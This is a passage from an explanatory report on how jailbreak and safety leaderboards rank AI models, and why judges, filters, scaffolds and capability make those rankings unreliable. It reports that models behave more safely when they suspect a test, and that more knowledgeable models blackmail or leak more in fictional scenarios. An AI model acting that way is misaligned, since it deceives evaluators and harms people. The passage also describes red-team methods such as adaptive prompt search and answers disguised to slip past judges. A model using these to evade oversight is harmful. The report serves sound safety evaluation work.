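The expert's attacks were far more effective than the random ones, but the order of the models stayed the same. The order of the bottom two is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of random attacks that are universal is 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok 4.5 and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks narrowed the gap between these two models. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini under random search and 1.7 times as many with the expert's attacks.

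Timm and colleagues also found that the two searches exposed much the same weak points. Across the ten combinations of those two models and five domains, the two searches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. But both searches drew on the same 67 building blocks, so agreement with a different team's attacks would be better evidence.

The estimated cost of breaking a model depends heavily on the assumed attacker. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply before testing them properly, and $954 for one who tests every candidate in full. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried, so the prices are useful for comparing models but not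 for estimating what a real criminal would pay. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

The ranking disappears in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Someone who cares mainly about biological weapons therefore can't use these prices to choose between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, though the two could still differ on attacks that work less than 75% of the time. The expert's attacks included 10 that were universal in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, although the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one in every other domain.

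### What zero out of 1,000 can mean

Two models had no universal jailbreaks at all, but that doesn't establish that none exist. Let q be the share of all the possible combinations that would be universal against a model. The chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the largest q that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

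Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After n trials with no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3 ÷ n. For the 500 expert-guided attacks, the limit is 0.6%. The expert didn't choose the attacks at random, so this limit applies only to the kind of attacks this expert would pick.

FAR.AI's pool contains more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. Claude Fable 5's clean record is therefore compatible with the pool containing 300,000 universal jailbreaks, or none. The 0.3% limit also assumes that the automated judges caught every success, but they missed about 24% in a check against human labels.

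The $14,000 figure comes from the same reasoning. It is the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists but is rare enough to have escaped the search. If FAR.AI had drawn 10,000 attacks and still found nothing, the figure would have been about ten times higher without any change to the models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same figure because they passed the same tests, but this isn't evidence that they are equally secure. No universal jailbreaks were found for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either, so the results can't show whether either company's newer model is an improvement.

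The leaderboard's biggest gap is that it leaves out adaptive attacks. Some of FAR.AI's attacks included a follow-up message, but the message was the same whatever the model replied. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that search against the live model because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that such attacks can work especially well on the best-defended models, the same ones their own attacks couldn't separate. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast were also tied until someone tried an adaptive attack. Such an attack could also separate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and either could prove more resistant. Meeting FAR.AI's minimum standard therefore shows only that a model resists fixed attacks.

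### Hours to a jailbreak

The red team at Britain's AISI can adapt its attacks as much as it likes, and it records how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the team's leader, Davies (2025), reported that one model took about 10 minutes to break and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

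A single jailbreak time can leave out large differences between types of request. In one example from the same talk, jailbreaking a model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Times also varied among the latest models from different companies, from around 30 minutes for some to around five hours for others. Davies saw much less progress against attackers who can alter a model's weights, as they can with any open-weight model. In the Qatar tests, where Qwen3.5-27B had near-perfect scores, attackers could only send the model text, not change its weights.

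The change from 10 minutes to seven hours became the best-known number. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents it as a 40-fold increase, between two particular models, in the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations" and didn't mention biology in that passage. A reader could easily think that AI models in general had become 40 times harder to misuse.

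Even for those two models, the ratio is shaky. The team broke the first with a public attack that it already knew, so the 10 minutes included no time for discovering anything. Luck matters too. Suppose the red team had the same chance of success in every minute of work. If two models were equally secure, the chance that one would take at least r times as long as the other is

2 ÷ (1 + r)

For a tenfold difference, such as 30 minutes versus five hours, that is 18%. For the 42-fold difference between 10 minutes and seven hours, it is just under 5%. Real red-teaming is less random than that because people learn as they go, but one timing per model is weak evidence for ranking companies. Several independent teams attacking each model would give a much better idea of how much the times vary.

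Attackers also improve, so times from different years are hard to compare. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, the team came up with more sophisticated attacks. The later team's seven hours may therefore reflect a bigger improvement in the model than the ratio suggests.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. The earlier seven-hour figure was for biology, so the difference doesn't show that safeguards have weakened. The article also describes the team using an algorithm to send another system thousands of prompts until its safeguards failed. The New York Times withheld that system's name for safety reasons, and Davies didn't name the models in the 30-minute and five-hour comparison either. The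 secrecy is understandable, but it prevents buyers from using some of the most realistic tests to compare products.

AISI says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. A few weeks after the newspaper's report, FAR.AI ran 1,500 fixed attacks on each of two OpenAI models and found no universal jailbreak in either. Both results can be right, because a skilled team that can change its approach for six hours can put much more effort into an attack than a prewritten list of prompts allows.

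## How the choice of judge changes the ranking

Two testers can send the same attacks to the same models and report different success rates if they disagree about which responses were harmful. A large test produces too many responses for people to read, so the judge is usually another AI model.

### How an AI judge works

The tester gives the judge the harmful request, the model's response and a rubric that defines what counts as harmful. The judge returns a label such as "harmful" or "not harmful", or a score that the tester converts into a label by choosing a cut-off. Some judges are general-purpose chat models that follow a rubric in their instructions. Others are smaller models trained only to classify content.

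A judge can miss a harmful response or flag a harmless one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses it labels harmful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it labels harmful.

Let a be the true success rate of an attack, with one response per goal. A share a of the responses is then harmful, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of those. The remaining 1 − a are harmless, and it flags a fraction FPR of those. On average the tester will therefore report

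measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe models look different. Both models comply with half of the harmful requests, so a = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. Suppose that its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The measured rates are

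first model: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%

second model: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%

A tester who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would find 80% for both models and no reason to doubt the 14-point gap.

Judges can make different errors on different models because models phrase their answers differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one of them based on GPT-4, often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. In *Into the Gray Zone* (2026), AI judges overstated an attack's success relative to human ratings by 25 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That ten-point difference could reverse a close ranking. But the error isn't always so uneven. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), a panel of five people reported slightly lower success rates than the AI judges did, but the order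 of the models stayed the same.

A judge's false alarms distort rankings most when models rarely fail. Suppose one model complies with 2% of harmful requests and another with 4%, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful responses from each. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless responses and 1% of the second's, the measured failure rates are 6.7% and 4.6%. The first model complies half as often but ranks as less safe, because nearly three quarters of its recorded failures are false alarms.

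### Rewording the judge's instructions

A tester can also change the results by rewording the judge's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, the public benchmark that Cisco sampled for its DeepSeek test. Zhang then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge every response under 12 sets of instructions that were worded differently but used the same definition of harm, which produced 28,812 judgments.

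The judge labeled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the wording of the judge's prompt. Some of the changes in wording were trivial. The rate was 15.3% with a prompt that addressed the judge as a "senior AI safety evaluator" and 33.3% with one that addressed it as a "seasoned content safety specialist" and had a few other small differences.

These are the harmful-response rates under four of the 12 wordings:

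| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% | 8.3% | 16.8% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 17.8% | 29.0% |

To measure how much the order changed, Zhang used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. If there are no ties,

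tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs

Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The six models form 15 pairs. Wordings 1 and 2 put all six models in the same order, so tau is 15 ÷ 15 = 1, even though DeepSeek's rate nearly triples between them. Wordings 3 and 4 agree on 13 pairs and disagree on two: Claude Sonnet 4.6 is ahead of both Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 under wording 3 and behind both under wording 4. Tau is then (13 − 2) ÷ 15, or 0.73. Changing only the judge's instructions moves Claude from third place to fifth.

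The mean tau across all the wordings was 0.89, or slightly less than one reversed pair out of 15. The order changed less than the scores because a stricter wording raised most models' rates together. Two models swap places only if the wording affects one more than the other by enough to close the gap between them.

The gap between two models can change a lot even when their order stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate is 1.5 times GPT-4.1's under wording 1 and more than four times GPT-4.1's under wording 2. A tester who used only one wording could report that GPT-4.1 was safer on this test, but could not reliably say by how much.

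Zhang also checked how much the rankings depended on which requests were used, by repeatedly drawing new samples from the original 400. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places between at least two wordings in 83.6% of the samples. DeepSeek V3 stayed last in almost every sample. Zhang describes MiniMax M2's first place as equally stable, but the detailed results show it trading places with GPT-4.1 in 51.5% of the samples, so only the last place in this ranking is stable.

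The type of harm mattered even more than the model. The rate for copyright requests swung 39.6 points between wordings, and no other category swung more than 5.4. Copyright made up a quarter of the test, so it could move an overall rate by about ten points, while all the other categories together could move it by less than three. Someone worried about chemical and biological weapons can ignore most of the 24-point headline figure, because the rate for those requests swung only 4.3 points. That is still large for a category with an average rate of only 5.5%. The harassment results didn't move at all, but the judge found no harmful responses there under any wording, so they are weak evidence that its verdicts on harassment are reliable.

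When Zhang divided the wordings among three judge models, the mean tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs. This drop doesn't isolate the effect of changing the judge, because GLM-5, the new judge that flagged the most responses, also received the wordings that had been harshest when Claude was the judge. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also among the models being ranked. No people labelled the responses, so the study can't show which wording was most accurate.

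### When judges do little better than guessing

For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues ran five attacks on four open-weight models using 100 HarmBench requests, and used an automated judge to pick out responses that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, even though they counted partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work in practice as harmful.

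Four other judges were then tested on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful and guessing would score 50%. On average, the judges did only slightly better than that. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. When the attacker simply repeated plain requests, HarmBench's own judge was right about 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

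On a whole benchmark, these judges would be more accurate than "coin flip" suggests, because people labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out the plain refusals, which make up most of a normal test and are much easier to classify. The design also can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed. All four judges were specialised models from 2024 or earlier, and a current frontier model might do better. But the flagged responses determine an attack success rate, so mistakes about them matter more than their share of the test suggests.

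A judge's mistakes can also inflate an attack's measured success rate without anyone intending it, especially when the attacker makes many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts at a goal and the tester counts any flagged response as a success, the chance of a recorded success is 63%, the same as if the model complied 1% of the time and the judge made no mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags only 0.1% of the responses from a second, equally harmless model, the chance is about 10%. A ranking based on 100 attempts would then show a large gap between two equally safe models.

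One of the five attacks in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the automated judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were actually harmful. Another attack used a judge's scores to guide its search, which can lead it to prompts whose responses the judge wrongly flags as harmful. As the attacks progressed, the share of responses that people considered harmful stayed roughly flat.

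The researchers suggest collecting several flagged responses for each request before counting a success, which makes it more likely that at least one is real. They also found that keeping only the 41 requests that judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%. This makes the measurement more reliable but covers fewer requests, and a model's worst weaknesses could be among the 59 discarded.

### Disagreement between judges and across languages

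False alarms were the main problem in that study, but other judges mostly err by missing harmful responses. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven specialised judges on 35,508 responses to disguised harmful requests in Chinese. Four models had written the responses, and the reference labels counted about 20% of them as unsafe. The last column below applies the formula for the measured rate to three of the judges:

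| Judge | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Measured unsafe rate (reference: 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 64% |

The same responses could therefore get an unsafe rate of 7% or 64%, depending on the judge. YuFeng-XGuard's 23% is close to the reference figure partly by luck, because its false alarms roughly offset the third of unsafe responses it missed. If a new model's responses triggered fewer false alarms, its measured unsafe rate would fall even if the model were just as unsafe.

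The two most effective attacks in the study disguise the harmful content in the answer. They produced unsafe responses 91% and 70% of the time, but none of the seven judges flagged more than about a quarter of the unsafe responses to either attack. A leaderboard that relied on one of these judges would record both attacks as mostly unsuccessful. The reference labels also have limits, since other AI models assigned most of them and experts checked only samples.

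Judges also disagree more about some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models' judgments of the same responses in English and five other languages. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

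Alpha ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French for judgments of whether responses about violence and similar harms were safe. It was close to zero in every language for automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, even though pairs of judges gave the same answer at least 73% of the time. Most of the judges rated nearly everything safe, so they would often have matched by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the responses unsafe, on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give such advice. A more accurate judge wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what safety means.

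Translation could also change a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one response safe in English but unsafe in Hindi. The reason it gave for the Hindi rating was a lack of warnings, but the English original lacked them too. A judge validated in English may not work as well for a company that serves customers in Hindi. The study used responses from only one model and had no human labels, so it can't show whether translation would change a ranking or which judge was right.

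### Stricter rubrics

Testers could try to reduce disagreement by defining success more strictly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, sort responses into five levels, including full compliance and partial compliance, meaning help that is incomplete but still usable. They can then calculate a strict success rate that counts only full compliance and a lenient one that counts both. These are the results for one conversational attack on 200 harmful goals:

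| Model | Full compliance only | Full or partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 20% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 73% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 34% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 84% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is first and Gemini 2.5 Flash last under both rules, but Gemini 3 Flash drops from third place to fifth under the lenient rule. Chance could explain that drop, because its scores are close to those of the two models that overtake it. The scores change much more than the ranking does, with Claude's rate nearly quadrupling. Publishing both rates takes almost no extra work once the judge has assigned the levels, but a buyer still has to decide whether partial help counts as a failure.

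A strict rubric also doesn't remove the judge's influence. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same instructions and the same 190 responses, GPT-4o labelled 12.1% as full compliance and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. The researchers chose GPT-5.2 as their judge, and in a later check people agreed with only 58% of its full-compliance labels. The researchers still estimate that it was right 98% of the time about whether a response was fully compliant, because most responses were easy to rule out. A tester who published only the 98% would give readers too much confidence in the full-compliance labels.

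People don't fully agree with each other either. When two people labelled the same 50 responses, their agreement on full compliance was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Human labels are the best check available, but one person's labels are an imperfect standard.

### Panels of judges

Another option is to take a majority vote of several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. In both cases, the running cost is three times that of a single judge.

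Judges often make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. On responses that all the other judges had misclassified, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues add that a panel can become less consistent if its members define safety differently.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) describes a panel of seven judges, two of which copy the methods of the public JailbreakBench and AILuminate tests. Chance-corrected agreement among the seven was only about 0.23. It rose to 0.805 when the researchers kept only the high-confidence cases, but a benchmark that did the same would leave out many of the hardest responses to classify. A panel can still show how much a result depends on the judge. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that its judges' verdicts were only moderately correlated, so it reports results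 under several of them.

### Human labels and statistical correction

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model. People label a sample of a model's responses, and the tester compares their labels with the judge's to estimate TPR and FPR. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives a corrected success rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

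For the two models measured at 46% and 60%, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60. Both equal 50%, so the false gap disappears.

Correcting for a judge's errors requires human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error for the corrected rate that allows for uncertainty in both the labelled sample and the test. In one of its examples, about 200 labels bring the 95% interval below ten points, partly because the corrected rate is close to zero. For the model that measured 60%, the same method would give an interval about 18 points wide with 200 labels, even if the test were unlimited in size. A leaderboard with 50 models would need 10,000 labels for that precision, and more for each new model.

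Reusing the judge's error rates from one model's responses for the other models can make a comparison worse, although it would save a lot of labelling. If the tester applied the first model's error rates to the second, the second model's corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, or 73%, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data on exam questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but one AI judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with error rates shared between the models put it 33.0 points behind. When Fiedler used separate labels for each model, the same formula gave an interval so wide that either model could have been far ahead. A different correction method ranked the models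 correctly but overestimated Gemma's lead at about 14 points. Safety tests can go wrong in the same way, though the errors may be larger or smaller.

The correction also becomes unstable when a judge can barely tell harmful responses from harmless ones. The formula divides by the difference between TPR and FPR, which is then close to zero, so small errors in the estimates are magnified. The correction is therefore least reliable for the judges that most need it. Fiedler advises testers to report the judge's error rates for each model and, if those are poor or differ widely, to make a weaker claim about which model is better.

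## How filters, agent software, capability and test awareness affect safety scores

Two testers who use the same requests, attack and judge can still rank models differently, because a safety score also depends on the software around the model, the model's knowledge and its awareness of being tested. These factors can change the ranking only if they affect some models more than others.

### Filters around the model

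Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' services, which include filters, and tests open-weight models without filters. An attacker can't switch off the filters around GPT or Claude, and has no reason to add filters to a downloaded model.

The rule therefore gives proprietary models a second line of defence. Suppose a model refuses a share m of harmful requests by itself, and a filter stops a share f of those the model would have answered. The service as a whole refuses

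R = m + (1 − m)f

If a proprietary model refuses 80% of harmful requests by itself and its filter stops three quarters of the rest, the service scores 95%. An open-weight model that refuses 85% without a filter scores ten points lower, although the model itself refuses more. With an equally effective filter it would score about 96%, which is the figure a company planning to add one should compare with the 95%.

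Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate chart for open-weight models, which all get the same treatment. Comparing proprietary models only with each other doesn't remove the effect of filters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes testing four models under "identical conditions", but only the attacks were identical. Each company used its own filters, which were part of what FAR.AI wanted to rank.

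The model writes its own refusals, which can depend on the conversation and on any standing instructions. A refusal by the service comes from a separate filter, which the company can change quickly without changing the model's name.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) show in *RefusalBench* that a content filter can account for all of a model's refusals of plainly harmful requests. In May 2026 they sent 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, in sets of three that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. They also sent 15 plainly harmful requests, five times each. Four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 refused all of these, and every Claude refusal came back as a block by a content filter. Claude's result is good evidence of how the service responds, but it can't show what the models would have written without the filter.

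Weidener and colleagues then varied the standing instructions on a subset of 36 requests. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models they tested, but by 27 to 87 points for models from three other companies. A filter that ignores the instructions would explain this difference if it made most of the decisions for Claude. The researchers also note that 99.8% of Claude's refusals carried the same reason code, but this is weaker evidence because their procedure automatically gave that code to filtered responses.

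A broad filter can raise a model's refusal rate without making it any better at recognising danger. To separate the two, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J:

J = share of the riskiest requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything has a J of 0, and one that refuses only the riskiest requests has a J of 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at refusing the riskiest requests, so its extra refusals mostly blocked harmless research. However, even the riskiest of the 141 requests had a legitimate research purpose, and a company could reasonably decide to refuse all of the riskiest ones or to answer some.

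FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report safety results both before and after they add protections. If they did this for filters, buyers could see how much of a score depends on the filter.

### Agent software

Many products put a model inside software that splits up tasks, calls tools or asks for a second opinion. Developers call this software a scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores for the model alone still hold inside one. The study covered six models and four set-ups:

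- a direct question with no scaffold;
- a loop in which the model can reason and use simple tools before answering;
- a critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the first one's draft;
- "map-reduce", in which the model breaks the question into smaller ones, answers each separately and combines the answers.

Gringras registered the main plan in advance and scored 60,112 responses on four benchmarks. The benchmarks cover social bias, common misconceptions, the balance between refusal and over-refusal, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. Averaged over all the models, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. That share barely changed with the loop (75.1%) or the critic (75.0%), but it fell to 68.6% with map-reduce.

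The averages conceal large differences between models. These are the shares of safe responses for the five models with results on all four benchmarks:

| Model | All benchmarks, direct | All benchmarks, map-reduce | Sycophancy, direct | Sycophancy, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% | 32.2% | 33.4% |
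| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Llama 4 rises from last place to second overall, and Opus 4.6's lead over it shrinks from 18 points to less than 2. Each overall figure is based on about 2,500 responses, so chance could explain the remaining gaps among the top four. On sycophancy, Opus 4.6 drops from first place to third.

Much of the damage seems to come from map-reduce dropping the answer options from multiple-choice questions, which three of the four benchmarks use. Gringras found signs of the options in only 8 of 423 inputs to the steps that answered the smaller questions, although some of the original questions had no options. Putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models on two of the benchmarks, but none of Llama 4's smaller loss. So customers of a company that uses map-reduce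 may not see the same drop in safety, since they rarely ask multiple-choice questions.

Changing the question format can also change which model scores higher, even with the same scaffold. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% when the questions were multiple-choice, but Opus won by 75% to 60% when the models wrote their own answers. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the written ones, so the scoring may explain part of the reversal. The choice of questions also matters, because Opus was ahead on the 500 multiple-choice questions in the main study.

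Agent software also lets a model act before it says anything. On 3 December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a preview of a safety test for agents. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet connection. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

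Models complied 26.9% of the time when their first move was to use a tool, compared with 2.1% when they started with text. An overall rate of 15% implies that about half the runs began with a tool. The first move may reflect a model's decision to comply or refuse rather than cause it, since a model that is about to refuse will usually just say so. But Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases the model refused after using a tool. A judge who read only the final message would count those runs as safe and so overstate the safety of models that tend to act first. Arena hasn't tested proprietary models yet but plans to use the same method on them.

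### Whether one average can stand for safety

Gringras also examined whether a model's average over all the benchmarks and set-ups is a stable measure of the model. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, mainly because some benchmarks are harder for every model, a difference that does not affect rankings. Rankings change when a benchmark is harder for some models than for others. This interaction explained 1.9% of the variation, slightly more than the 1.5% explained by overall differences between models.

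The generalizability coefficient, G, turns this into one number:

G = V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance between models that would persist with other benchmarks and set-ups of the same kind. E is the variance in the models' averages that comes from the tester's choice of benchmarks and set-ups. If G is 1, another selection would give the same result, while if G is 0, the averages don't help predict what another selection would give.

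Gringras estimated V at about 0.00069 and G at 0.251, which makes E about 0.0021. The square root of V is the standard deviation of stable differences between models, about 2.6 percentage points. The square root of E is the error added by the choice of tests and software, about 4.5 points. A model that leads by three points could easily lose its lead with a different selection of tests and software.

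The estimate of G is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, because only five models had complete results. G rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to 0 when the faulty records that Gringras removed are included. Tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the set-ups to 8 is projected to raise G to 0.51.

Gringras therefore rejects using a single composite index to decide whether to deploy a model, and proposes publishing a table with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each set-up. This is sensible, since whoever publishes an index should have to show that it is reliable. But an interval that reaches 0.879 doesn't show that composites are unreliable, and the four benchmarks measure unusually different things. An index of mostly refusal tests, like Artificial Analysis's, might be more reliable, and with 56 models Artificial Analysis could estimate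 its coefficient much more precisely.

Another weakness of the study, which Gringras discloses, is that Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the work of building the test software and was also one of the models tested. Leaving that model out reduced the map-reduce effect from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding doesn't depend on it. Still, someone else should repeat the study with software that a different model helped to build.

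### Capability

A more capable model may score better on a safety test simply because it understands the questions. In 2024, Ren and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* that scores on safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. They worried that a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one.

Two years later, Wang, Han and colleagues found less uniform results for agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, then used rank correlations to compare the results with scores on two knowledge tests, the broad exam MMLU and the harder science test GPQA.

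In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they were unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores, but the share of safe records that a model judged correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. Whether R-Judge looks like a test of capability therefore depends on which score one uses.

R-Judge's official score, F1, has a bigger problem. F1 combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records caught. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, and if a share π of the records is unsafe, it scores

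F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69 without reading anything. That beats five of the 21 models with valid results.

Lack of capability can also look like safety. The AgentHarm benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails gets credit for safety. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, at 0.89 out of 1. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Nemo did even worse on GPQA and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

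In a separate test with fictional scenarios, models with greater knowledge tended to behave worse. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks was −0.44 across 21 models. Capability can therefore raise a safety score, lower it or have little visible effect, depending on the test.

Such correlations are easy to misread when there are few models. Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only +0.02 between two of their safety measures, the AgentHarm score and the share of harmless records cleared on R-Judge. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off in which models that were reluctant to do harm were also too quick to flag harmless records.

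Even if the two measures are unrelated, seven models can produce a correlation that strong by chance more than one time in ten. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation across all 18 models isn't firm either, because removing a single developer's models could move it to between −0.22 and +0.39.

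Capability seems to be only weakly linked to jailbreak resistance. Davies showed results from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, in which models with higher GPQA scores tended to be only slightly harder to break. Davies attributes the large improvements to companies' deliberate investment in filters and training. AISI also found that the same model took far longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harms, which supports this explanation because general intelligence should have helped the model resist both.

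Older results in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* also show why knowledge and refusal need separate measurements. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both correctly answered 70% to 75% of a set of questions about hazardous chemistry. When the testers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half and o1 with under 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with under 15%, but it had answered only 45% of the questions correctly. A refusal test alone would give o1 and Gemini similar scores, although o1 could provide more accurate information about hazardous chemistry if its safeguards failed.

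### Test awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Gringras cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If evaluation awareness makes a model behave better, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in real use.

Suppose a model behaves unsafely at a rate u when it takes a situation to be real and at a rate v when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a share a of the tests. The tester will measure

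measured unsafe rate = (1 − a)u + av

The measured rate is too low by a(u − v). If that amount is the same for every model, all the scores shift together and the order stays the same. If it differs by more than the true gap between two models, they can change places, as in this invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate when the situation seems real (u) | 10% | 8% |
| Unsafe rate when it suspects a test (v) | 2% | 2% |
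| Share of tests it suspects (a) | 60% | 10% |
| Measured unsafe rate | 5.2% | 7.4% |

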